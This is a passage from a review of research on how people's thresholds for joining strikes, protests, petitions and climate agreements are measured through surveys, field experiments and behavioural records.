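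Because the story is about somebody else, respondents can reveal motives that they would not admit to having themselves. But they may also describe how they expect other people to behave. Comparing only "few" with "most" shows that thresholds lie somewhere between the two. To locate them more precisely, researchers would have to vary the number in smaller steps.

### Surveys that measure willingness and expectations

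Many surveys ask people whether they would act and what they expect others to do, but never connect the two in a conditional question. In research on strikes, this approach goes back to *Mobilization and participation* (Klandermans, 1984), a study of a Dutch union campaign in 1979. Its theory is that people weigh each consequence of taking part by how likely and how desirable they think it is. Klandermans separated three expectations about a strike: how many others will join, whether the strike will succeed if many do, and how much difference one's own participation makes.

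The separation explains why expecting a large turnout can have opposite effects. It encourages a worker who thinks the strike needs everyone, but one who thinks the strike will succeed anyway may stay at work. More recent evidence mostly points towards encouragement. Among 725 Dutch employees surveyed in 2010, willingness to strike rose with the support they expected from colleagues for joining, and was less strongly linked to the support they expected for not joining. However, as with the students and their sandwich boards, people who have already decided to strike may assume that their colleagues feel the same way.

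Surveys of protest have usually asked for even less. *Measuring and Analyzing Protest Potential From a Survey Data Recycling Framework* (Kwak, 2021) describes the standard question, which lists activities from lawful demonstrations to blocking traffic and asks people whether they have done each one, "would do" it, "might do" it or "would never do" it. The question does not mention turnout, so someone who would join a march of 10,000 but not one of 50 will probably choose "might do", along with people who are undecided.

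The standard protest question allows only one answer, so people who have protested before can't say whether they would do so again. Someone whose last demonstration turned aggressive ten years ago, for example, may not want to attend another. Some researchers assign scores to the answers, such as 1 for "have done" and 0.33 for "might do", but Kwak points out that nobody had checked whether the scores were right. Kwak estimated better weights using data on 4,684 people in 22 countries from a 1996 survey that asked about past and future protest separately. These weights measure willingness better but still don't account for the number of other protesters. Lüdemann complained in 1995 that researchers seldom tried to measure thresholds, and the standard protest question doesn't measure them.

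The largest comparison of people's own willingness to act with their expectations of others is a 2024 study of climate change by Andre, Boneva and colleagues, based on interviews with almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked whether people would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many of their compatriots they thought would do so. Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would, but on average people expected only 43 per cent of their compatriots to say the same.

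The survey did not measure thresholds, so it does not show that many more people would contribute if they knew how many others were willing to. Taken at face value, a person who is willing to pay while expecting 43 per cent of others to be willing has a threshold of 43 per cent or less. Correcting this person's expectation would not change their answer, because they have already said yes. It could change the answers only of the 31 per cent who did not agree to give 1 per cent, and some of them would refuse whatever others did. The correction might also lead more of those who said yes to actually pay, if they are waiting to see others pay. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people what they would do if 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of others actually paid.

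### Turning answers into a forecast

Suppose a survey does produce a full set of thresholds. In an invented example, a union has asked each member how many others would have to strike before joining them, and everyone can see how many are on strike at any time.

| Share of members | Share of others they need | Total on strike once they join |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 30% |
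| 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 15% | 50% | 65% |
| 15% | 60% | 80% |
| 20% | Would never join | 80% |

The first 10 per cent are just enough to bring out the second group. Together they make up 30 per cent, which brings out the third, and the strike grows until 80 per cent of members have joined. But if the second group in fact needs 15 per cent, the strike stops at 10 per cent. An error of five percentage points in the answers of a fifth of the members would therefore lead a researcher to predict a turnout of 80 per cent when the actual figure is 10.

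Sampling error alone could do this. If the union asked 1,000 randomly chosen members, its estimate that 10 per cent would strike regardless would have a margin of error of nearly 2 percentage points. The true figure could then be 9 per cent, in which case the second group would never join.

Other errors hardly matter. If the fifth group needs 65 per cent instead of 60, the strike still reaches 80 per cent, because 65 per cent have already joined by then. The union should therefore take most care in measuring the thresholds that would only just be met. It could also recruit extra early strikers to allow for error. If it persuades a quarter of those who would never join to strike from the start, the first group grows to 15 per cent, and the strike reaches 85 per cent even if the second group needs 15 per cent.

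A single forecast of 80 per cent does not show this uncertainty. It is more honest to run the calculation thousands of times with slightly different thresholds and group sizes, all consistent with the survey, and report how often the strike succeeds. If thresholds are gradual, as Macy and Evtushenko suggest, each run should also let people join a little before or after their threshold is reached.

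### Rounding, anchoring and empty promises

People asked for a percentage tend to choose a round one. The 56 bin users in Lüdemann's survey gave only 16 different answers, and 14 of these were multiples of five. None named a number between 10 and 25. Perhaps nobody had a threshold in that range, in which case a movement might stall there. Or people with thresholds of 12 or 18 could have said 10 or 25. A forecaster can't tell which, and should treat an answer of 10 per cent as a range.

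Anchoring can also shift the answers, as it seems to have done with the contribution tables in Prague and Lausanne. An interviewer who gives "say, 50 per cent" as an example will probably get more answers near 50. A ladder that starts at zero may produce different answers from one that starts at the top. Allen and colleagues randomized the order, which lets researchers check for this by comparing households that went up the ladder with those that went down. Showing each respondent only one level of turnout removes the problem of order but requires many more respondents.

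Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do when nothing depends on their answer and what they do when they have to give something up. It usually makes people look more willing than they are, so stated thresholds will tend to be too low. The size of the bias varies, and it hardly showed in the original Zurich contribution tables. Among 182 Canadian students surveyed in the weeks before and after a day of protest against tuition fees, those who intended to take part were more likely to do so. But most people who signed the Free State Project's pledge did not move in time. How much people have to give up to act probably explains much of the difference.

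Even modest hypothetical bias can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose a strike is forecast to reach 80 per cent of union members, but only four out of five people in each group keep their word. Only 8 per cent of members then walk out at the start, and the strike ends there because the second group is waiting for 10 per cent. A forecaster who corrected only the final total would still predict 64 per cent. The correction has to be made at every level of turnout before the total is calculated.

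### When people have reasons to hide the answer

Some respondents know their threshold but would rather not reveal it. Under a repressive government, admitting that one would protest if 10,000 others did may be nearly as dangerous as protesting. People then hide their opposition, as in Kuran's theory, and a survey will overcount those who "would never" take part. For a respectable activity like recycling, people may instead understate their threshold by claiming that they would do it alone. Promising anonymity helps only if people believe the promise. In Mozambique, donations were anonymous, but households knew that the programme would receive their names and the number of shifts they had offered.

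People may also answer strategically. A union member might name a low threshold in the hope that the results will encourage others, or a high one to make others commit first.

A list experiment lets people who fear exposure answer without revealing whether they would take part. Researchers give half the respondents, chosen at random, a list of four harmless activities and ask only how many of them they would do. The other half see the same list with a fifth item, such as joining a protest that 10,000 others had joined. If the first half answer 1.60 on average and the second half 1.85, about 25 per cent of people would join such a protest. Repeating this with different turnouts for different groups would trace out F(x), as a factorial survey does.

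This protection makes the estimates less precise. With 1,000 people in each half, and answers that typically vary by about one item, the margin of error is around 9 percentage points either way. Estimates this rough can show whether hidden support for a protest is widespread, but they can't reliably detect a difference of one percentage point, which was enough to decide whether the strike spread in the union example.

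## Field experiments that change what people expect others to do

A survey can only ask people how they would respond to a larger turnout. A field experiment can lead some of them to expect one, then record whether they go. Protests suit this method because the date is public and people have to decide without knowing how many others will come. The usual design has four steps:

1. Before the protest, participants say whether they plan to go and guess how many of the other participants will.
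2. Closer to the day, the researchers tell a random subset how many participants said they planned to go.
3. Everyone guesses again.
4. After the protest, everyone reports whether they went.

The researchers reveal people's plans because nobody knows the real attendance in advance, and inventing a figure would mean deceiving people.

People tend to assume that others will do what they themselves have chosen to do, a bias called false consensus. Choosing the subset at random keeps this bias from being mistaken for an effect of expectations on behaviour. Suppose 100 people all guess that 8 per cent of the others will go, and coin flips decide which of them learn that 17 per cent plan to. Those who learn this will expect a larger turnout than the rest, but not because of their own intentions. If they then attend at a different rate from the rest, the change in expectations is the likely cause.

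### Hong Kong students and the march of 2016

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) used this design in *Protests as Strategic Games* to study the Hong Kong democracy movement's march on 1 July 2016. At one university, 1,234 students completed all three online surveys. A guess within 2 percentage points of the truth earned HK$10, a little over one US dollar.

In the first survey, 17 per cent of students said they would go or probably would. The average guess was close to this, at 15.8 per cent, but individual guesses varied widely. About 26 per cent of the students who guessed too high planned to go, compared with 14 per cent of those who guessed too low, which is the pattern false consensus would produce.

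On the day before the march, the researchers reminded two thirds of the students of their guesses and told them the true figure. This raised some students' expectations and lowered others', so the results have to be split by first guess. The student numbers in brackets are calculated from the published percentages.

| | First guess too low | First guess too high |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 873 | 361 |
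| Effect of the information on expected attendance | +4.5 points | −9.5 points |
| Attended, among those not told | 3.5% (10 of 288) | 0.9% (1 of 113) |
| Attended, among those told | 1.4% (8 of 585) | 7.3% (18 of 248) |

Students who learned that more people planned to attend the protest than they had thought became less likely to attend themselves, while those who learned that fewer did became more likely to. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that each additional percentage point of expected attendance lowered a student's chance of attending by about 0.55 percentage points. Participation was therefore a strategic substitute, whereas recent theories of protest had mostly assumed that it was a complement.

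The two effects nearly cancelled out in the whole sample, so 3.1 per cent of the students who received the information attended, compared with 2.7 per cent of the others. Researchers who had not asked for the first guess would have missed both effects.

Only 37 of the 1,234 students went to the protest, so the result rests on few people. If four of the 113 uninformed students with high guesses had gone instead of one, the gap in that column would have been 3.7 points rather than 6.4. The fall in attendance among students with low guesses was only marginally significant. The finding is more convincing because expectations and attendance moved in opposite directions in two separate groups.

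The students reported their own attendance, and some might have hidden it for fear of the authorities. Cantoni and colleagues checked for this with list experiments, which hide individual answers. Students expressed as much support for Hong Kong's independence when asked directly as they did in the list experiment. Only support for violence was higher in the list experiment, by 17 percentage points. Students were therefore probably honest about whether they attended the march, which was peaceful and legal.

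Two other common problems would have pushed the results the other way, making participation look like a complement. Students who wanted to please the researchers might have taken a high figure as a hint that they should go, and others might have taken it as a sign that the cause was a good one.

The information was true but predicted turnout poorly. Although 17 per cent of students had planned to go, only 3 per cent did. The whole march drew about 26,000 people, while the students had expected over 140,000 on average. A bookseller whom the mainland authorities had detained was due to lead the march but withdrew that morning, fearing for his safety, and his withdrawal may have kept people away.

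### Climate protesters in four German cities

Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, repeated the experiment with a broader group. They surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne before and after the global climate strike of 20 September 2019, the first that the organisers had explicitly invited adults to join. About 11 per cent of the sample attended their local protest, so the result is based on roughly 166 protesters, compared with 37 in the earlier experiment.

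In the first survey, between 32 and 37 per cent of people in each city said they planned to go or were leaning towards it. Two thirds of the sample, chosen at random, later learned the figure for their city. This raised expected attendance by 4.2 percentage points among people whose first guess was too low and lowered it by 5.5 points among the rest. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues estimate that each additional point of expected attendance lowered a person's own chance of going by about 0.67 points, a slightly larger drop than in Hong Kong.

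In the simple correlation, by contrast, people who expected more others to attend were slightly more likely to attend themselves. Without the randomly assigned information, a researcher would have concluded that expecting a large protest draws people to it. But false consensus, the tendency to assume that others will act as we do, could produce the same correlation.

The fitted model also gives a rough response schedule for the average person:

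| Change in expected attendance | Predicted chance of going |
|---|---|
| 20 points lower | 33% |
| No change | 14% |
| 20 points higher | 4% |

The top and bottom rows depend heavily on the shape of the curve the researchers assumed, because the information moved expectations by only about 5 points on average. The data are also less reliable because people earned nothing for accurate guesses, and because a technical problem delayed the last survey until December, when they had to remember what they had done about eleven weeks earlier.

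Universität Hamburg's press release *Local Protests Increase Reach* (2023) suggests several reasons why people stayed away from protests they expected to be large. Some dislike crowds or packed trains, and others think the protest will make its point without them. The experiment changed only expectations, so we can't tell which of these reasons mattered. Perino advises organisers not to exaggerate the expected turnout.

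### Opposite responses on the left and the right

Researchers who tell people about one another's plans have only one true figure to report. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022) used turnout forecasts instead, so they could show people different figures without lying. They collected forecasts from police, journalists, academics and people close to the organisers, then randomly showed each participant either a high or a low one.

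The protests were rallies by the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) and counterprotests by left-leaning groups, held in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019. Hager and colleagues recruited supporters of both sides through Facebook advertisements. The forecasts for each side were 5,000 or 10,000 people in Berlin and 1,000 or 3,000 in Erfurt. The 1,464 participants were unusually active. They had attended five earlier protests on average, and 34 per cent were certain to attend this one, according to the paper's appendix.

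| | AfD supporters | Counterprotesters |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a high forecast for their own side on willingness to go | −6.1 points | +5.8 points |
| Effect of a high forecast for the other side | None detected | None detected |

Other people's participation was thus a substitute for one's own among AfD supporters and a complement among their opponents, in the same cities on the same days. These figures measure intended participation, which is usually higher than actual attendance. In Berlin, the researchers also asked people to send a photograph of themselves at the protest, and the photographs supported the finding for the left.

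Hager and colleagues attribute the difference to social motives. People on the left had closer ties to their movement and got more enjoyment from its protests, which had music and a party atmosphere. Most Germans also approved of the counterprotests and disapproved of the AfD's protests, so a large crowd brought the counterprotesters more praise and the AfD's supporters more scorn. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the effects, because the researchers randomized the forecasts and not the motives, and the two groups differ in many other ways.

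Substitution also appears in work that is less public than marching. In a nationwide experiment with a major European party, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022) told some canvassers how many of their peers intended to canvass during an election. After learning this number, those who had underestimated it planned to canvass less themselves, and then did less. A further survey of party supporters found that free riding was an important motive but that people's reasons for responding varied widely. Many people can therefore respond in the opposite direction from the average.

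### Friends made at a protest

Marching can also lead people to march again. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, studied 849 students at the same Hong Kong university. In 2017, they offered a randomly chosen 45 per cent of the students HK$350 to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 1 July march, which required attending it. They made some of the others a similar offer to report on crowding in metro stations, to check whether the money alone made a difference.

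The researchers also divided students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year of entry. They made the offer to attend the march to almost nobody in some groups and to half or three quarters of the students in others.

The offer raised attendance by about 10 percentage points in 2017. A year later, with no payment offered, the students who had received the offer were still about 5 points more likely to attend than those who had not. Attending in 2017 because of the offer therefore made a student nearly 50 percentage points more likely to attend in 2018. This lasting effect appeared only in groups where at least half the students had received the offer. Students in those groups who had received it also reported more new friendships with politically active people.

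The participants' political views and their beliefs about other people had hardly changed. A week before the 2018 march, they were also no more likely to say that they planned to go. Their new friends may instead have helped them carry out their plans, for example by arranging where to meet.

This is weaker evidence for complements than it may seem, because the experiment did not change how many friends a student expected to see at the march. In 2017, the offer was about equally effective whether few or many of a student's group had received it, and students without the offer were no more likely to go when many around them had it. Sharing a subject and year with likely marchers was apparently not enough to raise turnout, and the effect came later, among people who had probably marched together.

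Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite two other studies that point to complements. González found that Chilean secondary-school pupils were more likely to skip school on national protest days in 2011 when others in their networks did. Manacorda and Tesei found that mobile phone coverage in Africa increased protest during economic downturns, in a pattern that fits complements among neighbours. Cantoni and colleagues had already objected that research of this kind cannot separate the effect of learning that others will go from the effect of learning when and where to go, or how bad conditions have become.

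### What could reconcile the results

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that friends and strangers affect people differently. Thousands more strangers make it more likely that a march will succeed without you, or that the police will break it up. A few more friends make the day more enjoyable and your absence more noticeable. The same person could treat strangers' participation as a substitute for their own and friends' participation as a complement to it. The 2016 Hong Kong experiment gave students information about the student body, and they probably already knew whether their close friends were going.

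Personal risk can also work in either direction. Granovetter's rioters were safer in a larger crowd, but the students in Hong Kong thought that a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. A person's risk is the chance of a crackdown multiplied by the chance of being arrested if there is one. In this invented example, it first rises and then falls:

| Marchers | Chance of a crackdown | Chance of arrest if there is one | Overall risk |
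|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 500,000 | 60% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Someone worried only about arrest would prefer a march of 500,000 to one of 10,000, and either to one of 100,000. If the regime attacks every protest, the chance of a crackdown is 100 per cent at every size, and the overall risk of arrest falls from 10 to 0.5 per cent as the march grows. This is why Cantoni and colleagues expect substitutes mainly where governments tolerate small protests, and complements where any protest is illegal.

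Another possible explanation is that protests often need a certain number of people to succeed. If a march needs about 100,000 people to force a concession, going may seem pointless to someone who expects 10,000 and unnecessary to someone who expects 400,000. People who care mainly about results will be most willing to go when they expect a turnout near 100,000. Hearing that more people will come encourages them if they had expected fewer than that and discourages them if they had expected more. One marcher in 100,000 will almost never decide the outcome, but people may still feel that their presence could.

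*Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024), a theory paper, examines how this balance changes when people have similar information, which helps them coordinate but also makes free riding more tempting. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026), a later paper on the same theory, summarizes the result that more similar information increases participation when success is hard to achieve and reduces it when success is easy.

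News of a large turnout seems to make people think a movement is more likely to succeed. In two experiments during a German national election, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (*The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, 2026) told people how many had attended major climate demonstrations. This strengthened their belief that the movement could achieve something but did not change their environmental attitudes or voting intentions. But greater confidence in a movement does not necessarily lead people to join its protests. The Hong Kong students also believed that larger marches were more likely to succeed, yet they were less likely to join one they expected to be large.

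Some people may care about being seen to take part, and attending a small march is a stronger sign of conviction than attending a huge one. Among the Hong Kong students who marched, those who had learned that turnout would be lower than they expected had friends with stronger views. Cantoni and colleagues treat this result as suggestive, and too few students marched to support a firmer conclusion.

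It may also matter whether people know what others have learned. A student who privately receives the true figure may assume that everyone else still has the wrong one. In *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment with 5,200 women in Kyrgyzstan to separate private from shared knowledge of how much support there is for women's political activism. An experiment with private messages may not accurately predict the effect of a public announcement, because an announcement also changes what people think others expect.

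Each experiment covers only part of the range of possible turnouts. In Hong Kong, the information raised expected attendance from about 8 to 13 per cent among students with low first guesses, and lowered it from about 28 to 19 per cent among those with high first guesses. Nobody tested whether students would march if they expected almost no one else to. A student who needs at least 2 per cent of the others to go, but loses interest above 10 per cent, would appear to show only substitution in this experiment. Cantoni and colleagues accept that the effect could change direction at other levels of turnout, even for the same march.

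### When a survey assumes that everyone has a minimum

Someone who would march only if few others did might say that they need no others to join, as many of the households in Mozambique did. A forecaster would then count them among the most dependable participants, even though they may be the first to stay home as the crowd grows. A ladder of questions avoids this mistake, and the experiments suggest using separate ladders for friends and strangers.

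An information experiment can't replace those questions, because it observes each person at only one level of expectation and so shows only the net change in a group. Among the Hong Kong students with low first guesses, raising expected attendance from about 8 to 13 per cent lowered actual attendance by 2.1 percentage points. If the information worked only through expectations, at least 2 per cent of these students would have gone at the lower level but not at the higher one. The true share could be larger if other students had minimums between 8 and 13 per cent, since they would have gone only at the higher level and offset part of the drop.

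Substitutes also change how a forecast behaves. The average figures from Hong Kong imply something close to this line, with both quantities in per cent:

attendance = 11 − 0.55 × expected attendance.

At the students' average expectation of 14.5 per cent, the line gives the actual attendance of 3 per cent. Expectations and attendance would match at about 7 per cent, so more students might have marched if they had expected fewer others to. If they next expected 3 per cent, about 9 per cent would go. If they then expected 9 per cent, about 6 per cent would go, and if they expected 6 per cent, nearly 8 per cent would. Attendance would swing around 7 per cent by smaller and smaller amounts, whereas in Granovetter's crowd it can tip towards everybody or nobody.

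These figures are only illustrative, since 3 per cent is outside the range the experiment tested. Cantoni and colleagues also warn against taking their estimate too literally, because the information changed what students expected of the rest of Hong Kong as well as of one another. But the calculation shows that a survey recording only minimums could badly mislead organisers. They might announce a high expected turnout to push people past their thresholds, and so lead some of their most willing supporters to stay at home.

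A stronger test would combine the two methods. Researchers could ask people whether they would attend at each level of turnout, give a random subset true information that changes their expectations, and then check who attends. If the answers are accurate, the information should change the behaviour only of people who gave different answers for the turnout they first expected and the turnout they now expect.

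## Thresholds inferred from records of who joined when

Many joint efforts leave dated records, such as petition signatures or posts on a social network, and researchers can infer thresholds from these long after the event. They usually count how many of a person's contacts had joined by the time that person did. If three of someone's ten friends had signed a petition before that person did, the researcher records a threshold of three friends, or 30 per cent. This count is at best an upper limit on the threshold, and it can be high even if the friends had no influence.

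### Spanish protesters on Twitter

On 15 May 2011, tens of thousands of people marched in 59 Spanish cities over the political response to the financial crisis. In *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network*, Gonzalez-Bailon, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues (2011) tracked 87,569 Twitter users for a month around that date. The data included 581,750 messages about the protests and about 6 million links showing who followed whom. Users counted as joining when they first posted a message with one of 70 protest hashtags. A user's threshold was the share of the accounts they followed that had already joined when the user did.

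These thresholds were spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1, with peaks at 0 and 0.5. Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues describe the users at 0 as the seeds of recruitment and those at 0.5 as conditional cooperators. Users who joined before the first big march had lower thresholds on average than those who joined later.

The even spread could arise without any influence, although it seems to show that people differ widely in how much encouragement they need. If 100 people all follow one another and each posts at a different time for reasons of their own, the first posts when nobody else has, the 50th when about half have, and the last when everyone else has. Counting the contacts who had already posted would give these people thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, even though none of them responded to anybody. An important similarity in the Spanish network is that 98 per cent of its users had posted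 by the end of the month. The figure is so high because the researchers built the network from people who had posted about the protests.

The media had ignored the movement before 15 May. The researchers reasoned that if news coverage then drew people in regardless of their contacts, more users should have had thresholds near zero after that date. They found no such increase. But many users' contacts had already posted by then, so someone persuaded by television alone on 20 May could still have had a high recorded threshold.

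The results also depend on which contacts a researcher counts. When Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues kept only links between users who followed each other, about ten times as many people had a threshold of zero. Many of these followed popular accounts that had already posted but did not follow them back.

### Petitions with a visible total

Everybody on the British government's petition site sees the same running total, so a researcher can study its influence without knowing who is friends with whom. *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2013) recorded hourly totals for 19,789 petitions with 7.3 million signatures between them. Half the petitions had only one signature, and 0.1 per cent reached the 100,000 needed for a parliamentary debate.

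The successful petitions grew fastest in their first hours. Those with 100,000 signatures after three months had collected an average of 3,000 in the first ten hours. If people's thresholds followed a bell-shaped curve, growth should have started slowly, sped up as the total passed most people's thresholds, and then levelled off. Yasseri and colleagues think that many people have thresholds low enough to sign almost any petition they support, and that an organiser's main difficulty is reaching them in time. *Petition Growth and Success Rates* (2013), a study of an earlier government site, gives thresholds a larger role. It suggests that the organiser's close contacts sign first, which encourages people with weaker ties and higher thresholds to sign too.

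Rapid early growth fits either account, but if awareness matters most, the number of signatures already there when someone signs mainly reflects when they heard about the petition. Someone who would have signed first but heard about it only after 5,000 others had signed would seem to have a threshold of 5,000.

Experimenters can separate the two by choosing which total people see. In *Social information and political participation on the internet* (2011), Margetts, John and colleagues asked 668 people whether they would sign each of six petitions on international issues. A control group saw no totals. The others saw totals from real petitions on the same issues, which varied randomly in size.

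| Total shown | Willing to sign |
|---|---|
| None | 61.5% |
| 7 to 98 | 60.6% |
| 1,189 to 575,000 | 63.4% |
| Over 1 million | 66.7% |

Only the totals over a million made a statistically significant difference to whether people signed. Margetts and colleagues suggest that there may be a tipping point at about a million, but the middle category is too wide for the experiment to locate it precisely. Most people who were willing to sign did not need to see any total. The totals did not significantly affect whether people donated money to the cause.

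Popularity can also affect which petitions people notice. In March 2012, the government site began listing its fastest-growing petitions on the homepage. Hale, John and colleagues (2018), in *How digital design shapes political participation*, found that people did not sign more petitions overall, but their signatures became more concentrated on the popular ones. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every petition gets the same number of signatures and close to 1 when one petition gets nearly all of them, rose from 0.85 to 0.92. A large total may therefore attract signatures by making a petition easier to find, even if nobody needs to see that many others have signed before signing.

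Some people may stop signing once a petition has enough support. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) examined petitions from 2015 to 2017 and found that fewer than expected went far beyond 10,000 signatures, the number that earned an official response, or far beyond 100,000. Organisers may have campaigned less after reaching these targets, or potential signers may have thought the petition had already succeeded. In the second case, the target acts as an upper threshold, which researchers cannot infer from a count of earlier signatures.

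### How the count overstates a threshold

Even if contacts do influence one another and every date in the record is correct, the number of contacts who joined before a person did will often be higher than that person's threshold. People check on their contacts only now and then, and several may join between checks. Berry, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion*, call this the opacity problem.

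In an invented example, Marta will join a campaign once two of her contacts have. When she checks on Monday, only one has joined, so she stays out. When she next checks, on Thursday, five have joined, so she joins too. A researcher who counts how many of her contacts have joined at that moment records a threshold of five. But the two checks show only that one contact was too few and five were enough, so her threshold could be anywhere from two to five.

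| Person | Contacts in at the last check before joining | Contacts in at the moment of joining | Threshold by counting | Threshold the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Luis | 1 | 2 | 2 | Exactly 2 |
| Inés | No earlier check | 5 | 5 | 0 to 5 |
| Pablo | 4 at the latest check | Never joined | None | At least 5, if he has one |

A person's threshold is higher than the number of contacts who had joined at the last check before that person joined, and no higher than the number who had joined by the time the person did. The record shows the exact threshold only when these two numbers differ by one, as with Luis.

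Pablo's record gives no upper bound on his threshold. He might join if a fifth contact did, or he might refuse whatever the others do. If he had never checked, the record would not even give a lower bound. Researchers who leave out everyone like Pablo will make the population look easier to recruit than it is, the opposite of the error in Marta's case.

More frequent checks help but cannot always solve the problem. In an example from Berry and colleagues, three people all know one another. One will join alone, and each of the others needs one contact to have joined. After the first person joins, one of the other two will respond slightly sooner. The slower one then joins after two contacts have joined, and so appears to need two. Berry and colleagues listed 115 combinations of links and thresholds, in groups of two to four people, that lead everybody to join. In 86 of them, at least one person's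 threshold is uncertain no matter what order people check in.

### How large the error can be

In one of their simulations, 5 per cent of people started a campaign and everyone else joined once 20 per cent of their contacts had. Estimating each person's threshold as the share of contacts who had already joined when that person did produced a roughly even spread from 0 to 1, and about a tenth of people appeared to need all their contacts to join first. The distribution from Spain looks much the same, so even if the Spanish users did influence one another, their thresholds may have differed far less than the counts suggest.

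Berry and colleagues also studied 50 hashtags among 3.2 million Twitter users. They assumed that a user saw what their contacts had done each time the user posted, so they could treat the times of the posts as a series of checks. The threshold was uncertain for 21 per cent of adoptions, excluding those by users who adopted a hashtag before any of their contacts. It was precise for 91 per cent of users who adopted when one contact had, but for only 66 per cent of those who adopted when two had.

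This uncertainty can reverse a conclusion. For 19 of the 50 hashtags, people seemed more likely to adopt after a second contact did than after the first when the researchers used the upper bounds, but less likely when they used the lower bounds. The first result suggests that people need encouragement from several contacts, and the second that one is usually enough for anyone who will adopt at all.

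The two results were more likely to conflict when people adopted a hashtag in bursts. That casts doubt on another finding from Spain, by Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues, that users with higher thresholds were more likely to join after a sudden rise in activity among their contacts. Such users may respond to bursts, but a burst also lets many contacts join between two checks, which would raise the recorded threshold of someone who needed only one or two.

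One remedy is to use the thresholds that are known precisely to estimate the rest. Berry and colleagues tested this in simulations where thresholds depended partly on a known personal trait. They fitted a model to the precise cases, which were fewer than 15 per cent of the total. The typical error was between 3.1 and 8.1 times the unavoidable error due to chance with simple counting, and between about 1.15 and 1.35 times with the model. The model may work less well on real data, because people who check often are more likely to have precise thresholds and may differ from people who rarely check.

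The model also needs traits that predict thresholds. Margetts, John and colleagues (2013), in *Leadership without Leaders*, suggest some candidates from public goods games. Extraverts and people who believe they control their own fate were more willing to contribute early, while agreeable people tended to follow.

The bounds are less certain when thresholds are gradual, meaning that each contact who joins makes a person more likely to join. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) cites research in which many people adopted a behaviour after only one contact had, even where further contacts made adoption more likely. On a different Monday, Marta might have joined after only one of her contacts had.

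### Contacts who share the same circumstances

The bounds also assume that people join because their contacts did. Friends often live in the same town, work for the same employer and read the same news, so they may act together without influencing one another. This difficulty is known as the reflection problem. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares it to watching a person and a mirror image move at almost the same time. Somebody who knew nothing about mirrors could not tell from the movements alone whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

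A simplified version of the model in Manski (1991), *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows how it arises. Suppose that a factory closes in some towns and that everyone in those towns is equally affected. Let m be the percentage of a town's people who join a protest, c the percentage whom the closure would bring out by itself, and b the number of percentage points by which a person's chance of joining rises for each extra point of participation in the town. Then

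m = c + b × m, so m = c / (1 − b).

If 60 per cent of people protest in towns with a closure and nobody does elsewhere, all the following explanations fit:

| Brought out by the closure alone (c) | Influence of others (b) | Total who protest (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 60% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 15% | 0.75 | 60% |

A larger sample of towns would not help distinguish the explanations, because they all predict the same turnout. But which one is right matters to an organiser, because a campaign that directly persuades another 5 per cent of people would raise turnout by 5 points under the first explanation, 10 under the second and 20 under the third.

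Manski also shows that a researcher who does not know whom people compare themselves with cannot work it out from their behaviour, or even establish that they influence one another. Joining dates rule out some explanations, since nobody can copy a contact who has not yet acted. But people may also join one after another because the same news reached them at different times, or because some acted on it faster than others. The same uncertainty applies to organisations, including the AI companies that have endorsed slower development one after another.

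Random assignment can separate influence from shared circumstances. Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, analysed an experiment on a mobile phone network that randomly varied whether a person had one or two friends it had encouraged to share a coupon. Berry and colleagues note that experimenters can also avoid the opacity problem by controlling how many active contacts each person sees.

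### What records offer that questions do not

Records show what people did, so researchers don't have to rely on what people remember doing or guess they would do at a turnout they have never seen. False consensus cannot distort the count of contacts who had already joined, because that count comes from dates rather than beliefs. Complete records also include failures. Over 99 per cent of the petitions that Yasseri and colleagues followed fell short of the 10,000 signatures needed for an official response, and interviews with veterans of well-known campaigns would miss nearly all of these failures.

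Researchers can also use records to check stated thresholds. If a worker says she joined a strike only because ten colleagues had already walked out, but the record shows that only four had, then ten was too high for that strike, whatever her reasons for joining. If another worker says he needed three, and the record puts his threshold between two and five, his answer is consistent with the record and narrows the range.

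## Conditional support for international agreements

Treaty records also show which states joined and when, but a state has no single threshold for joining, because voters, ministers, legislators and industries all influence its decision and each may respond differently to what other countries do. Most of the evidence on whether states cooperate conditionally comes from climate policy, where the payoffs resemble those of a public goods game. A country that cuts its emissions bears the cost, while every country shares the benefit.

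Researchers have mostly studied the public. Voters can punish a government for joining a costly treaty or for staying out, and they are much easier to survey than ministers.

### Choosing between two treaties

In a conjoint survey, respondents choose between two options whose features the researchers have set at random. Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, used this method with 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They published the final version a year later as *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*. An American might have seen a pair like this:

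| Feature | Agreement A | Agreement B |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost to an average household | $107 | $53 |
| Who pays | Rich countries pay more than poor ones | Each pays in proportion to current emissions |
| Countries taking part, out of 192 | 160 | 20 |
| Share of world emissions they produce | 80% | 60% |
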